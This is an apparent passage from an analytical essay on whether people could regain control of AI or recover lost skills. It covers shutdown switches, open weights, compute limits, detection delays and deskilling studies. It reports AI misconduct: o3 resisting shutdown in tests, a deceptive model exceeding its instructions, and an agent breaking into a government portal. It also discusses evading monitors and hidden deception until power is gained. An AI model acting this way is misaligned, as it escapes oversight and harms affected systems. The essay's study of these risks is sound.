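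Trial and error therefore works only if nearly all failures are reversible, so it cannot be used to prove that they are. The robot example has the same limitation, because it assumes that the owners can shut the robot down. A record of successful recoveries is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If 1 failure in 50 were permanent, people would still have more than a one-in-three chance of recovering from 50 in a row, and they could easily conclude that permanent failures don't happen.

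Learning also depends on visible failures, and an AI that behaved well until it had enough power would provide no small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception, and banks, for example, have financial controls that do not rely on the AI being honest. These advantages are reasons to expect developers to catch deception before a system gains power, but they provide little evidence about whether people could recover if developers missed it.

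### Whether the recovered losses all lie below a threshold

One objection to this view is that people may have recovered from every loss of control so far only because none was large enough to cross a threshold. If a ship can float with four compartments flooded but not five, its crew could truthfully report after the fourth that it had survived every flooding, even though the next one would sink it.

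How often people have regained lost control depends on how loss of control is defined. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines it as a state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. By that definition, a case from which people recovered was never a loss of control. Chin and colleagues count every skid on a wet road as a loss of control, which makes recoveries extremely common. Neither definition shows what would happen after a large loss of control over capable AI.

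Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Levels up to 4 depend mostly on how widespread the warning signs are, how many occur together and whether they cause harm. Only level 5 includes the failure of corrective measures. Incidents could therefore reach level 4 while people were still correcting every one, and those successes would not show whether the next correction would work.

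Those who think control could be regained can reply that we should expect many small, separate losses if there is no single threshold. The losses have different causes, affect different organisations and end when someone fixes the fault. This counts against all human control vanishing at once. But a system without a single threshold can still have several, as the Antarctic ice sheet does in its separate basins. People might likewise lose control of AI permanently in finance or in war while keeping it elsewhere.

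More recoveries of the same kind will not settle this dispute, because both sides expect them, but the time they take might be more informative. In the cubic equation, a system returns more slowly from a small disturbance as it approaches its threshold. The disturbance shrinks at a rate of 2 per unit of time when the driver is at 0, 0.86 at 0.3, and 0.19 at 0.38, just short of the threshold at 0.385. Recovery near the threshold takes about ten times as long as it does at 0. If organisations needed more and more time to correct similar failures as their use of AI grew, that would be a reason to suspect a threshold ahead, though not proof, because more complex systems take longer to repair anyway. The test would also miss an AI that waited until it could succeed, since there would be no earlier recoveries to time.

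## Whether AI could still be scaled back or withdrawn

The three views disagree first about whether anyone could lower the driver. People who fear a takeover think an AI would stop anyone who tried, people who fear dependence think society could not bear to do it, and those who expect recovery think somebody still could. No one has had to test this after a large loss of control, but smaller cases provide a fair amount of evidence about how easily people can scale AI back, which depends above all on what they are trying to withdraw.

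### Hosted models and published weights

The model behind ChatGPT is *hosted*, meaning that it runs on computers OpenAI controls, so OpenAI can stop it for everyone at once. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch that halts the output of models the company runs in its research within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the switch itself fails.

An off switch is useful only if the AI doesn't interfere with it, and some models have done so in tests. In 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 prevented its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, found that o3 complied every time once the instructions said that the shutdown took priority over its task. Conflicting instructions therefore explain the result better than a wish to survive. That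 is only partly reassuring, because people give conflicting instructions in real work too. Both sets of tests used o3, which is now old, and gave it access to the switch. Developers can put the switch out of a model's reach, but people who expect an AI takeover doubt that this would work against a much more capable system.

Nobody can centrally shut down a model whose *weights* are public. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. In early November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot can close its own service and delete the files from the site, but it cannot delete the copies that other people have downloaded. Similarly, the company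 Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but users put a mirror of it on the same site.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, is close to the best closed models. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored it 55, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. No open-weight model had scored so well against the leaders before. Anthropic has since extended its lead with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 in November, but Kimi K3.1 Pro will stay as capable as it is now for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

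Safeguards for such a model therefore have to come before release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%. If Moonshot decides next year that 81% was too high, it can publish a weaker model, but people who want the stronger one will already have it. They can also train their copies further, perhaps restoring some of what Moonshot took out.

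For now, the size of the model limits who can run it. Kimi's announcement describes it as a 3T-class model, with about 3 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, the weights fill 1.5 terabytes, nearly 50 times the memory of a high-end graphics card for home computers. Most copies in use probably run in data centres, which a government could inspect. Smaller models are harder to trace. In a 2025 review, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

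Open weights are a serious obstacle to withdrawing a dangerous capability, but a much smaller one to reducing dependence on a model. Suppose 5,000 organisations hold a copy of a model and 99% of them delete it when a government asks. The government has almost entirely succeeded if it wanted to stop the economy from depending on the model. But if it wanted to keep a dangerous capability away from everyone, 50 copies remain, and any one of them is enough to start spreading the model again.

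The owner of a hosted model can also lose the ability to withdraw it, as with a published model, if someone steals its weights or the AI copies them out. Once a working copy was running elsewhere, the owner would be able to shut down only the original. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list copying weights to external servers among documented behaviours, though their list mixes controlled experiments with real deployments.

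### How falling costs weaken limits on computing power

If governments cannot recall a model, they could still restrict the computing power needed to run it, but this gets harder as the same capability becomes cheaper every year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

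The cost of a capability falls fastest when it is new, by about 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. They also warn that benchmark costs are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analysed 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. After adjustment for quality, prices roughly halved each year, falling by 0.73 log points. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models produce more text as they reason and this outweighed the lower price of each word. The estimated rate of decline in quality-adjusted prices depends heavily on which benchmarks are used to measure quality. When Zhu left out those whose questions may have leaked into training data, it shifted by 0.49 log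 points a year, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

Suppose a dangerous task needs $1 million of computing today, and a regulator inspects every customer who spends more than $100,000.

| Rate at which the cost falls | Time until the task costs less than the limit |
|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | 11 months |
| 4.7-fold a year | 18 months |
| Half each year (0.73 log points) | just over 3 years |
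| No fall per completed task | never |

Epoch's measure is more relevant here because someone trying to evade a limit will look for the cheapest way to do the task, whatever the average buyer pays. To keep up with a 13-fold annual fall, the regulator would have to lower the limit to about $7,700 after one year and $590 after two. At $590, it would be inspecting many ordinary customers.

A limit on the number of chips would stay effective longer than a limit on spending, because part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. A commenter on the article by Roodman and Bye adds that investors have subsidised AI companies' losses, so some of the fall may not reflect better technology. But raw computing capacity understates how much work chips can do. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while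 raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a regulator who tracked only raw capacity would have missed much of the growth.

All these figures concern running models, whereas the main legal thresholds concern training them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the threshold in California's frontier AI law is 10²⁶. Lower running costs do not directly affect these thresholds, but better training methods let developers match the capability of older models while staying below them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the law, relies on legal compute thresholds, while the company's older Preparedness Framework does not.

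Limits on computing power can delay the spread of a capability by months or a few years. They are most useful against the newest systems, which are also most likely to be able to take control. They do little against a capability that has been public for two or three years.

### Reversals that companies have already carried out

Companies have scaled back or withdrawn AI several times, and the difficulty has varied.

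| Reversal | Who decided | How long the public had used it | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | 3 days | about a day's work |
| GPT-4o itself, August 2025 to February 2026 | OpenAI | 15 months | protests, and a second attempt |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run, August 2026 | OpenAI | not at all | delay |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | not at all | an upgrade due in October |
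| Waymo's freeway rides, November 2026 | California, then Waymo | about a year | slower routes for passengers |

The two GPT-4o cases are useful to compare because they involve the same company and model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made the model flatter its users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began restoring the earlier version on 28 April and needed about 24 hours. Few people wanted to keep the flattering version, and the earlier one was ready to use.

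Retiring the whole model was much harder. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company finally retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. OpenAI had complete technical control, and a newer model was available for free. The delay came from people who did not want to switch, a small example of the resistance that those who worry about dependence expect. Such resistance can also fade, since most users had moved on within six months.

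When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the model had no users who could object. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked for without checking back. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The loss was short-lived, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A month earlier, OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the pause followed an internal test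 in which an unreleased model had accessed outside systems.

On 11 November 2026, a California regulator barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the cars kept running on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week. California thus reduced an AI system's authority only in the setting where it had failed. The restriction was tolerable partly because passengers who wanted to take the freeway could still find a human driver.

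In every case, the party that made the decision still had control. OpenAI and Waymo owned the systems, and nothing suggests that any of the systems tried to prevent the reversal. The cases are good evidence that companies can lower the driver before a loss of control, and sometimes do so at their own expense, but they don't show whether anyone could lower it afterwards. They are also a biased sample, since we rarely hear about companies that considered a withdrawal and decided against it.

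### The time it takes to notice

People have to notice a problem before they can respond to it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or kept access to the server. The government later tabled documents in parliament that show where the delays occurred, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

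| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office knows | 92 |

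Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The complaint is fair, though more than half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI had recorded the breach, which it found by searching back through billions of runs. Stricter disclosure rules would not have shortened that part. California's law, for example, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it.

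OpenAI can react far more quickly when its monitoring catches something. In early September it told two members of the US Congress that automated alerts go to its researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). OpenAI's response may therefore take half an hour if an alert goes off and two months if none does, and a switch that works in 35 seconds would barely shorten those two months.

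This matters because, as the inverse-square law describes, a system can survive a brief crossing of its threshold but not a long one. The time above the threshold runs from the crossing, noticed or not, until somebody lowers the driver. In the Medicare case, the driver was the freedom OpenAI gave its internal agents. The company announced tighter limits on its research systems on 18 August, 60 days after the breach and more than three weeks before it told Australia. The Medicare breach did not push anyone past a point of no return, and nobody knows how long people could safely leave a more serious one undetected. If they could leave it for years, as with an ice sheet, a 60-day delay would matter little. If AI agents can copy themselves or take over other computers within hours, detection would have to be hundreds of times faster.

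### Who can order a shutdown

The owner of a hosted model can stop it at any time. Governments have much less authority, mostly over products on sale. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This is the broadest such power described here, but it covers only the EU market, and a recall would not retrieve published weights that people had already downloaded.

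It would also have helped little against the Medicare breach. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so there was no product to withdraw. The same is true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. A company that shelves a model can also keep using it in its own research. Taking a risky system off the market may therefore leave it running inside the company, where recent incidents began.

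In the United States, OpenAI answered a letter from Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui asking about the July attack, but did not hand over the logs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention a 2025 Senate bill that lists loss of control among the incidents the Department of Energy may need to evaluate, though evaluating an incident would not necessarily mean being able to stop it. Australia plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

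Emergency plans are at a similarly early stage. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Somani and colleagues at RAND, treats such incidents as something governments and companies still have to prepare for. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Tkeshelashvili and colleagues work, ran two tabletop exercises in which participants talked through a simulated loss of control. The exercises revealed a gap in knowledge about what such an event would involve. Policymakers in particular lacked general awareness, while researchers at AI companies were already concerned with the details.

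The Medicare breach was an unplanned test of how an AI company would warn the government in an emergency. OpenAI emailed its warning to an address for security tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. Four bodies that would matter in an emergency, including the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute, learned of the breach only nine days after the email. These delays happened because the company and the government had no established route for such a warning, not because of any technical obstacle. That is easier to fix than most of the problems in this section.

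### What it costs to use that authority

Someone with the authority to stop an AI system may still find stopping it too expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. If the company had to stop all its models for a month and could neither cancel its contracts nor use the machines for something else, it would waste over $3 billion, not counting lost sales. A month's stop in 2023 would have wasted about $36 million. As the investment grows, a board or a government is likely to demand stronger evidence of danger before ordering a stop.

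Competition also makes AI harder to scale back, because a company that holds back alone falls behind its rivals. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the month OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was soon to be free for anyone to download, briefly outscored the best model OpenAI was selling. Withholding Astra kept a deceptive model from the public but did not slow frontier AI development as a whole.

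In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and discuss commercial and national competition alongside human interests. The company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by the leading companies and government measures that change their incentives. OpenAI has also promised to support international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop, even if this holds back its own models. So far these are statements of intent. An agreement would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of stopping, but the idle machines would cost as much as before.

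### Exercises that would provide better evidence

Much of this uncertainty concerns practical matters that can be tested. A government could ask a developer to withdraw one widely used model for a day, without telling the staff who operate it when the order will come. It could then publish how long the last copy took to stop, which services failed, and which users had to be exempted. One exercise would reveal little, but a series would show a trend. If the list of exemptions grew every year, people would be losing the ability to withdraw AI, even though they could still shut down the model itself. If the list stayed short while the use of AI increased, the fear of dependence would look exaggerated.

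Detection needs a separate test, because a shutdown exercise starts after someone has decided to shut the system down. Developers could let outsiders stage harmless rule-breaking by AI agents without telling the monitoring team when, then publish how much the team found and how quickly. To test whether an open-weight model can be withdrawn, a government could ask every hosting company in its territory to stop serving it, then count how many copies were still publicly available a month later.

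Such results could largely settle whether people can still withdraw AI systems that do not resist. They would be much weaker evidence about a system that would resist, because an AI that expected to be switched back on the next day would have no reason to interfere with a drill.

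## Whether human skills and institutions would recover after withdrawal

Switching off an AI system returns people to their earlier position only if they can still do the work it did. Predictions about whether they could recover differ between models of dependence because the models are based on different assumptions about relearning. Experiments have measured the loss of skills far more often than their recovery.

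Performance can drop for several reasons right after people lose access to AI. They may have lost a skill, or they may still have it but work more slowly without the tool, as a carpenter does when a power saw breaks.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The most discussed field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and ran it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without the system after its introduction with those from the three months before. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).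 Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which made room for patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. The data do not include how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, so hurried examinations could explain part of the fall in the detection rate.

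*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections, including that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination went from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas stayed the same. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen male doctors. Some of the doctors and centres with the highest rates may have had unusually high rates that autumn by chance.

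Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% they had managed without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, AI had raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. Either this system helped much less than usual, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that exposure to AI had made doctors in the trials' control groups worse at finding adenomas, and that the trials therefore overstated how much AI helped.

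Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill, because they still did nearly half of their later examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If AI were withdrawn permanently, their attention might recover within days, whereas lost skill would require retraining. The centres kept using AI, so it's unclear from the study which happened. In their reply to published letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe the study as a way of generating hypotheses.

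*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports a trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The seven inexperienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. Adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of finding one were almost the same after AI as before it (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34). In the Polish study the odds fell to 0.69 of their earlier level, which is below this interval. The two studies measured different outcomes in doctors with different experience, so they do not directly contradict each other.

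The trial is reassuring about skill, but it provides little evidence about recovery because these doctors had not measurably got worse. Other work on colonoscopy is also fairly reassuring. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that among six doctors, those who had trained with AI did better when they later worked independently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

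### What a few minutes of AI help does to later work

Randomised experiments avoid most of the problems of before-and-after comparisons. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three such experiments. About half the participants could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems, and the rest worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems unaided.

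| Task | People analysed | Solved unaided after using AI | Solved by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who could not do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. In the second experiment, they tested everyone on easy fractions beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

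People who had used AI also skipped more problems, though in the second experiment this difference could have been due to chance. Most of the harm was among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The groups had done about equally well at the start, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not have caused the difference.

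Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change how long people think a task should take, so unaided work feels harder and people become more likely to ask for help the next time. That would be a self-reinforcing feedback, but the experiments did not measure whether it is strong enough to sustain itself. Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately afterwards. Participants are unlikely to have forgotten fractions in that time. They had more likely missed some practice or lost patience, and a night's sleep might have removed the whole effect. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether it lasts for hours or days.

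Immediate tests do not always show harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people used AI to find the root cause of a problem and then answered questions about it without help. Part of their advantage carried over, and there was no sign that using AI earlier had made anyone worse. But the questions were about the same problem, so the result shows what people remembered about it, not whether they could have solved another.

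Longer exposure is more worrying. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor had practice grades 48% higher, but later exam results 17% lower, than those without it. Park and colleagues report that a version of the tutor that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the decline. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) discusses another study, in which people's accuracy on new items, measured just after they used AI, fell over several weeks. That study had no comparison group working without AI, so boredom or harder items might also explain the fall.

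The students had failed to acquire the skill, which researchers call *never-skilling*. This differs from losing a skill because someone who never learned to solve equations has no earlier ability to return to after withdrawal. A lapsed expert may recover with practice, and *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls restoring that practice the most straightforward remedy in principle. A generation that never learned has to start from the beginning, and it needs teachers. If it can still learn at the normal rate, this counts as slow recovery, even if it takes as long as a whole education.

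### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. Access returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had met the authority's conditions (Fortune, 2023). Because the ban came suddenly and neighbouring countries had none, economists could use public records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the work of Italian programmers with that of programmers elsewhere.

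| Analysis | Period after the ban began | Main result in Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | first five working days | software releases fell by half for two days, then returned to normal |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | first four working days | no overall change in output, but a rise among less experienced users |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | four weeks of ban and four weeks after | output 6.4% lower during the ban |

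The first result needs the most caution. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found the fall only in releases (finished versions of software), and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Releases are rare, and broader measures of output did not change significantly. Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaces the earlier one and covers over 36,000 users. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. ChatGPT was often wrong about code in early 2023, so beginners may have been better off without it.

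In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for longer. Besides the fall in output, they found that Italian programmers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban. Once ChatGPT was back, programmers' knowledge sharing (reviewing code, reporting problems and joining discussions) rose by 9.6%. This gain came with AI available, so it does not show whether people could relearn to work without it.

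It also isn't clear that the programmers had lost any skills they would need to relearn. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began. The 6.4% fall in output was measured against the eight weeks before the ban, when programmers already had ChatGPT, so their output might simply have returned to its level of the previous autumn. The fall would be evidence of lost skill only if their output dropped below its level before ChatGPT's release.

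The withdrawal was also incomplete. Programmers could still use rival chatbots and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a jump in Italian searches for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country. The Italian case is therefore mildly reassuring about a brief, partial withdrawal soon after adoption. The same ban would be a much harder test in 2026, because programmers have had more than three years to change their habits and many now leave whole tasks to AI agents.

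### Pilots and the upkeep of unused skills

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite research in which heavy automation had weakened airline pilots' manual flying. Lambiotte cites another experiment, in which automating flight planning eroded the cognitive skill it replaced. Automation can therefore weaken pilots' judgement about what to do as well as their ability to do it by hand.

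How fast people lose skills is much less certain. Park and colleagues report that 38% of airline pilots in one study failed basic tests of situational awareness after prolonged use of the autopilot, and derive a rate of forgetting of 0.002 a month. At that rate, a pilot who never practised would take about 29 years to lose half of the skill. A loss of 38% would take about 20 years, which suggests that Park and colleagues treated the share of pilots who failed as the share of skill that each pilot had lost. But the pilots who passed may have lost no skill, and some of those who failed might have failed even before they first used an autopilot.

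Airlines deal with fading skills by sending pilots back to the simulator at regular intervals. Because this training maintains skills that pilots still have, it does not show how much would come back after ten years without practice, or how quickly. It does show that retraining requires a simulator, an instructor who can still fly by hand, and an employer willing to pay for both. In one of the letters about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals similarly set regular periods in which doctors work or train with the AI off. They argue that doctors who leave some of the searching to AI may put their effort into other parts of the examination, and that this is harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it would need if the AI failed.

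### Why an institution may not recover even if its members could

A hospital, airline or ministry can do things that none of its employees can do alone. To do them without AI, it needs skilled people, posts in which newcomers can learn, someone who remembers how the work was done before AI, records that people who were not there can understand, and working equipment. Battu assumes for the same reason that weak capabilities are harder to rebuild.

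Suppose a hospital department has 20 specialists whose careers last 25 years and whose ages are evenly spread. One retires every 15 months and is replaced by a trainee who has worked beside a specialist for five years. In year 0, the hospital brings in AI and stops training. If it withdraws the AI and reopens the training posts in year 15, eight specialists remain, four of whom will stay long enough to train a successor. With one trainee per specialist at a time, the department has eight members in year 25, 16 in year 30 and its full 20 again by year 35. The recovery is slow, but it requires only those two steps and time.

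If the hospital waits until year 20, four specialists will still be working, but all of them will retire before a trainee could finish training. The department will die out even if the hospital stops using AI that day. A full department would keep renewing itself under the same conditions. The same level of AI use therefore allows two lasting states, and withdrawal alone cannot move the hospital from one to the other. The point of no return comes five years before the last specialist leaves.

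The hospital could recover by hiring specialists from elsewhere or persuading its own to retire later, just as lake managers can restore a turbid lake with a second intervention. Hiring works if other hospitals kept training specialists. If they all stopped at about the same time because they bought the same AI, there would be nobody to hire. Good textbooks and recordings might let a few people teach themselves, in which case the department would slowly recover even after the later withdrawal.

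The American nuclear weapons programme lost a capability in much this way, without any AI. Until 1989, a plant in Tennessee made a secret material called Fogbank for warheads. When the government later decided to refurbish one type of warhead, it needed more. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the programme had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers built a new facility and reconstructed the old method, but the material still came out wrong. They eventually discovered that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential, and that modern cleaning removed it. The original workers had not known this either, so rehiring all of them would not have been enough.

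The programme rebuilt the ability through direct intervention, using money and new research, and finished roughly a year behind schedule. The new order for Fogbank was not enough to restore it, and waiting would not have restored it either. The engineers also had advantages that a society deeply dependent on AI might lack. They were replacing only one process, their country had plenty of trained chemists, and their customer would pay almost anything.

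None of this measures AI's current effects on institutions. Most of the evidence on AI and skill covers individuals over minutes to weeks, and *When AI performs, what remains?* describes AI's effects on organisations as largely inferred.

### Trials that would tell slow recovery from hysteresis

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a study that would improve on most of those above. Teams that do a recurring task would receive an AI checking tool in random order, so that at any time some had used it for longer than others. Researchers would measure expertise beforehand, then remove the tool during controlled tests and count the errors people caught without it. The random order would separate the tool's effect from other changes over the same months, which the Polish study could not do. The paper also lists recovery time as still to be measured.

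Measuring recovery requires withdrawing the AI permanently and tracking performance until it levels off. A study that stopped early would miss the difference between full and partial recovery. If the detection rates in the Polish study reflect a real loss, one hypothetical group of doctors might close 10% of the remaining gap to the earlier rate of 28.4% each month. Another group might improve just as fast at first, but by closing 20% of the remaining gap to 25.4% each month, and then level off there.

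| Months after withdrawal | Full but slow recovery | Recovery that stops halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 24.0% | 23.9% |
| 6 | 25.2% | 24.6% |
| 12 | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| 24 | 27.9% | 25.4% |

After two years, a trial would need roughly 5,000 colonoscopies in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing a group that would recover fully from one that wouldn't. After three months, it would need about a million. The kind of three-month follow-up most hospitals could afford would therefore find improvement in both groups and miss that one of them would never recover fully.

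Levelling off below the old rate would still not prove hysteresis. The doctors would be two years older, and their patients might have changed. A comparison group that never used AI would control for most of these changes. A stronger test would give half of the doctors whose rates had not recovered intensive retraining for a few months, then return everyone to the same ordinary work without AI. If skill has only one stable level, the two halves should drift back together. If the retrained doctors stay at 28% and the others at 25% under the same conditions, there are two stable levels. The same logic applies to removing fish from a turbid lake and watching whether the water stays clear.

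Trials should also vary how long people use AI before losing it. This would help distinguish slow recovery, in which people reach the same level of skill but take longer after longer use, from a threshold, in which they might recover after one or two years of use but not after three. For models in which people choose whether to use AI, the most useful number to measure is the speed of relearning, because it sets the threshold for return.

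Institutions need the same kind of trial, run on whole departments instead of individuals. Besides errors, researchers would have to count the people who can do the work unaided and, more importantly, how many of them will stay long enough to train someone else. A hospital could learn this from its personnel files now, well before performance tests showed a decline.
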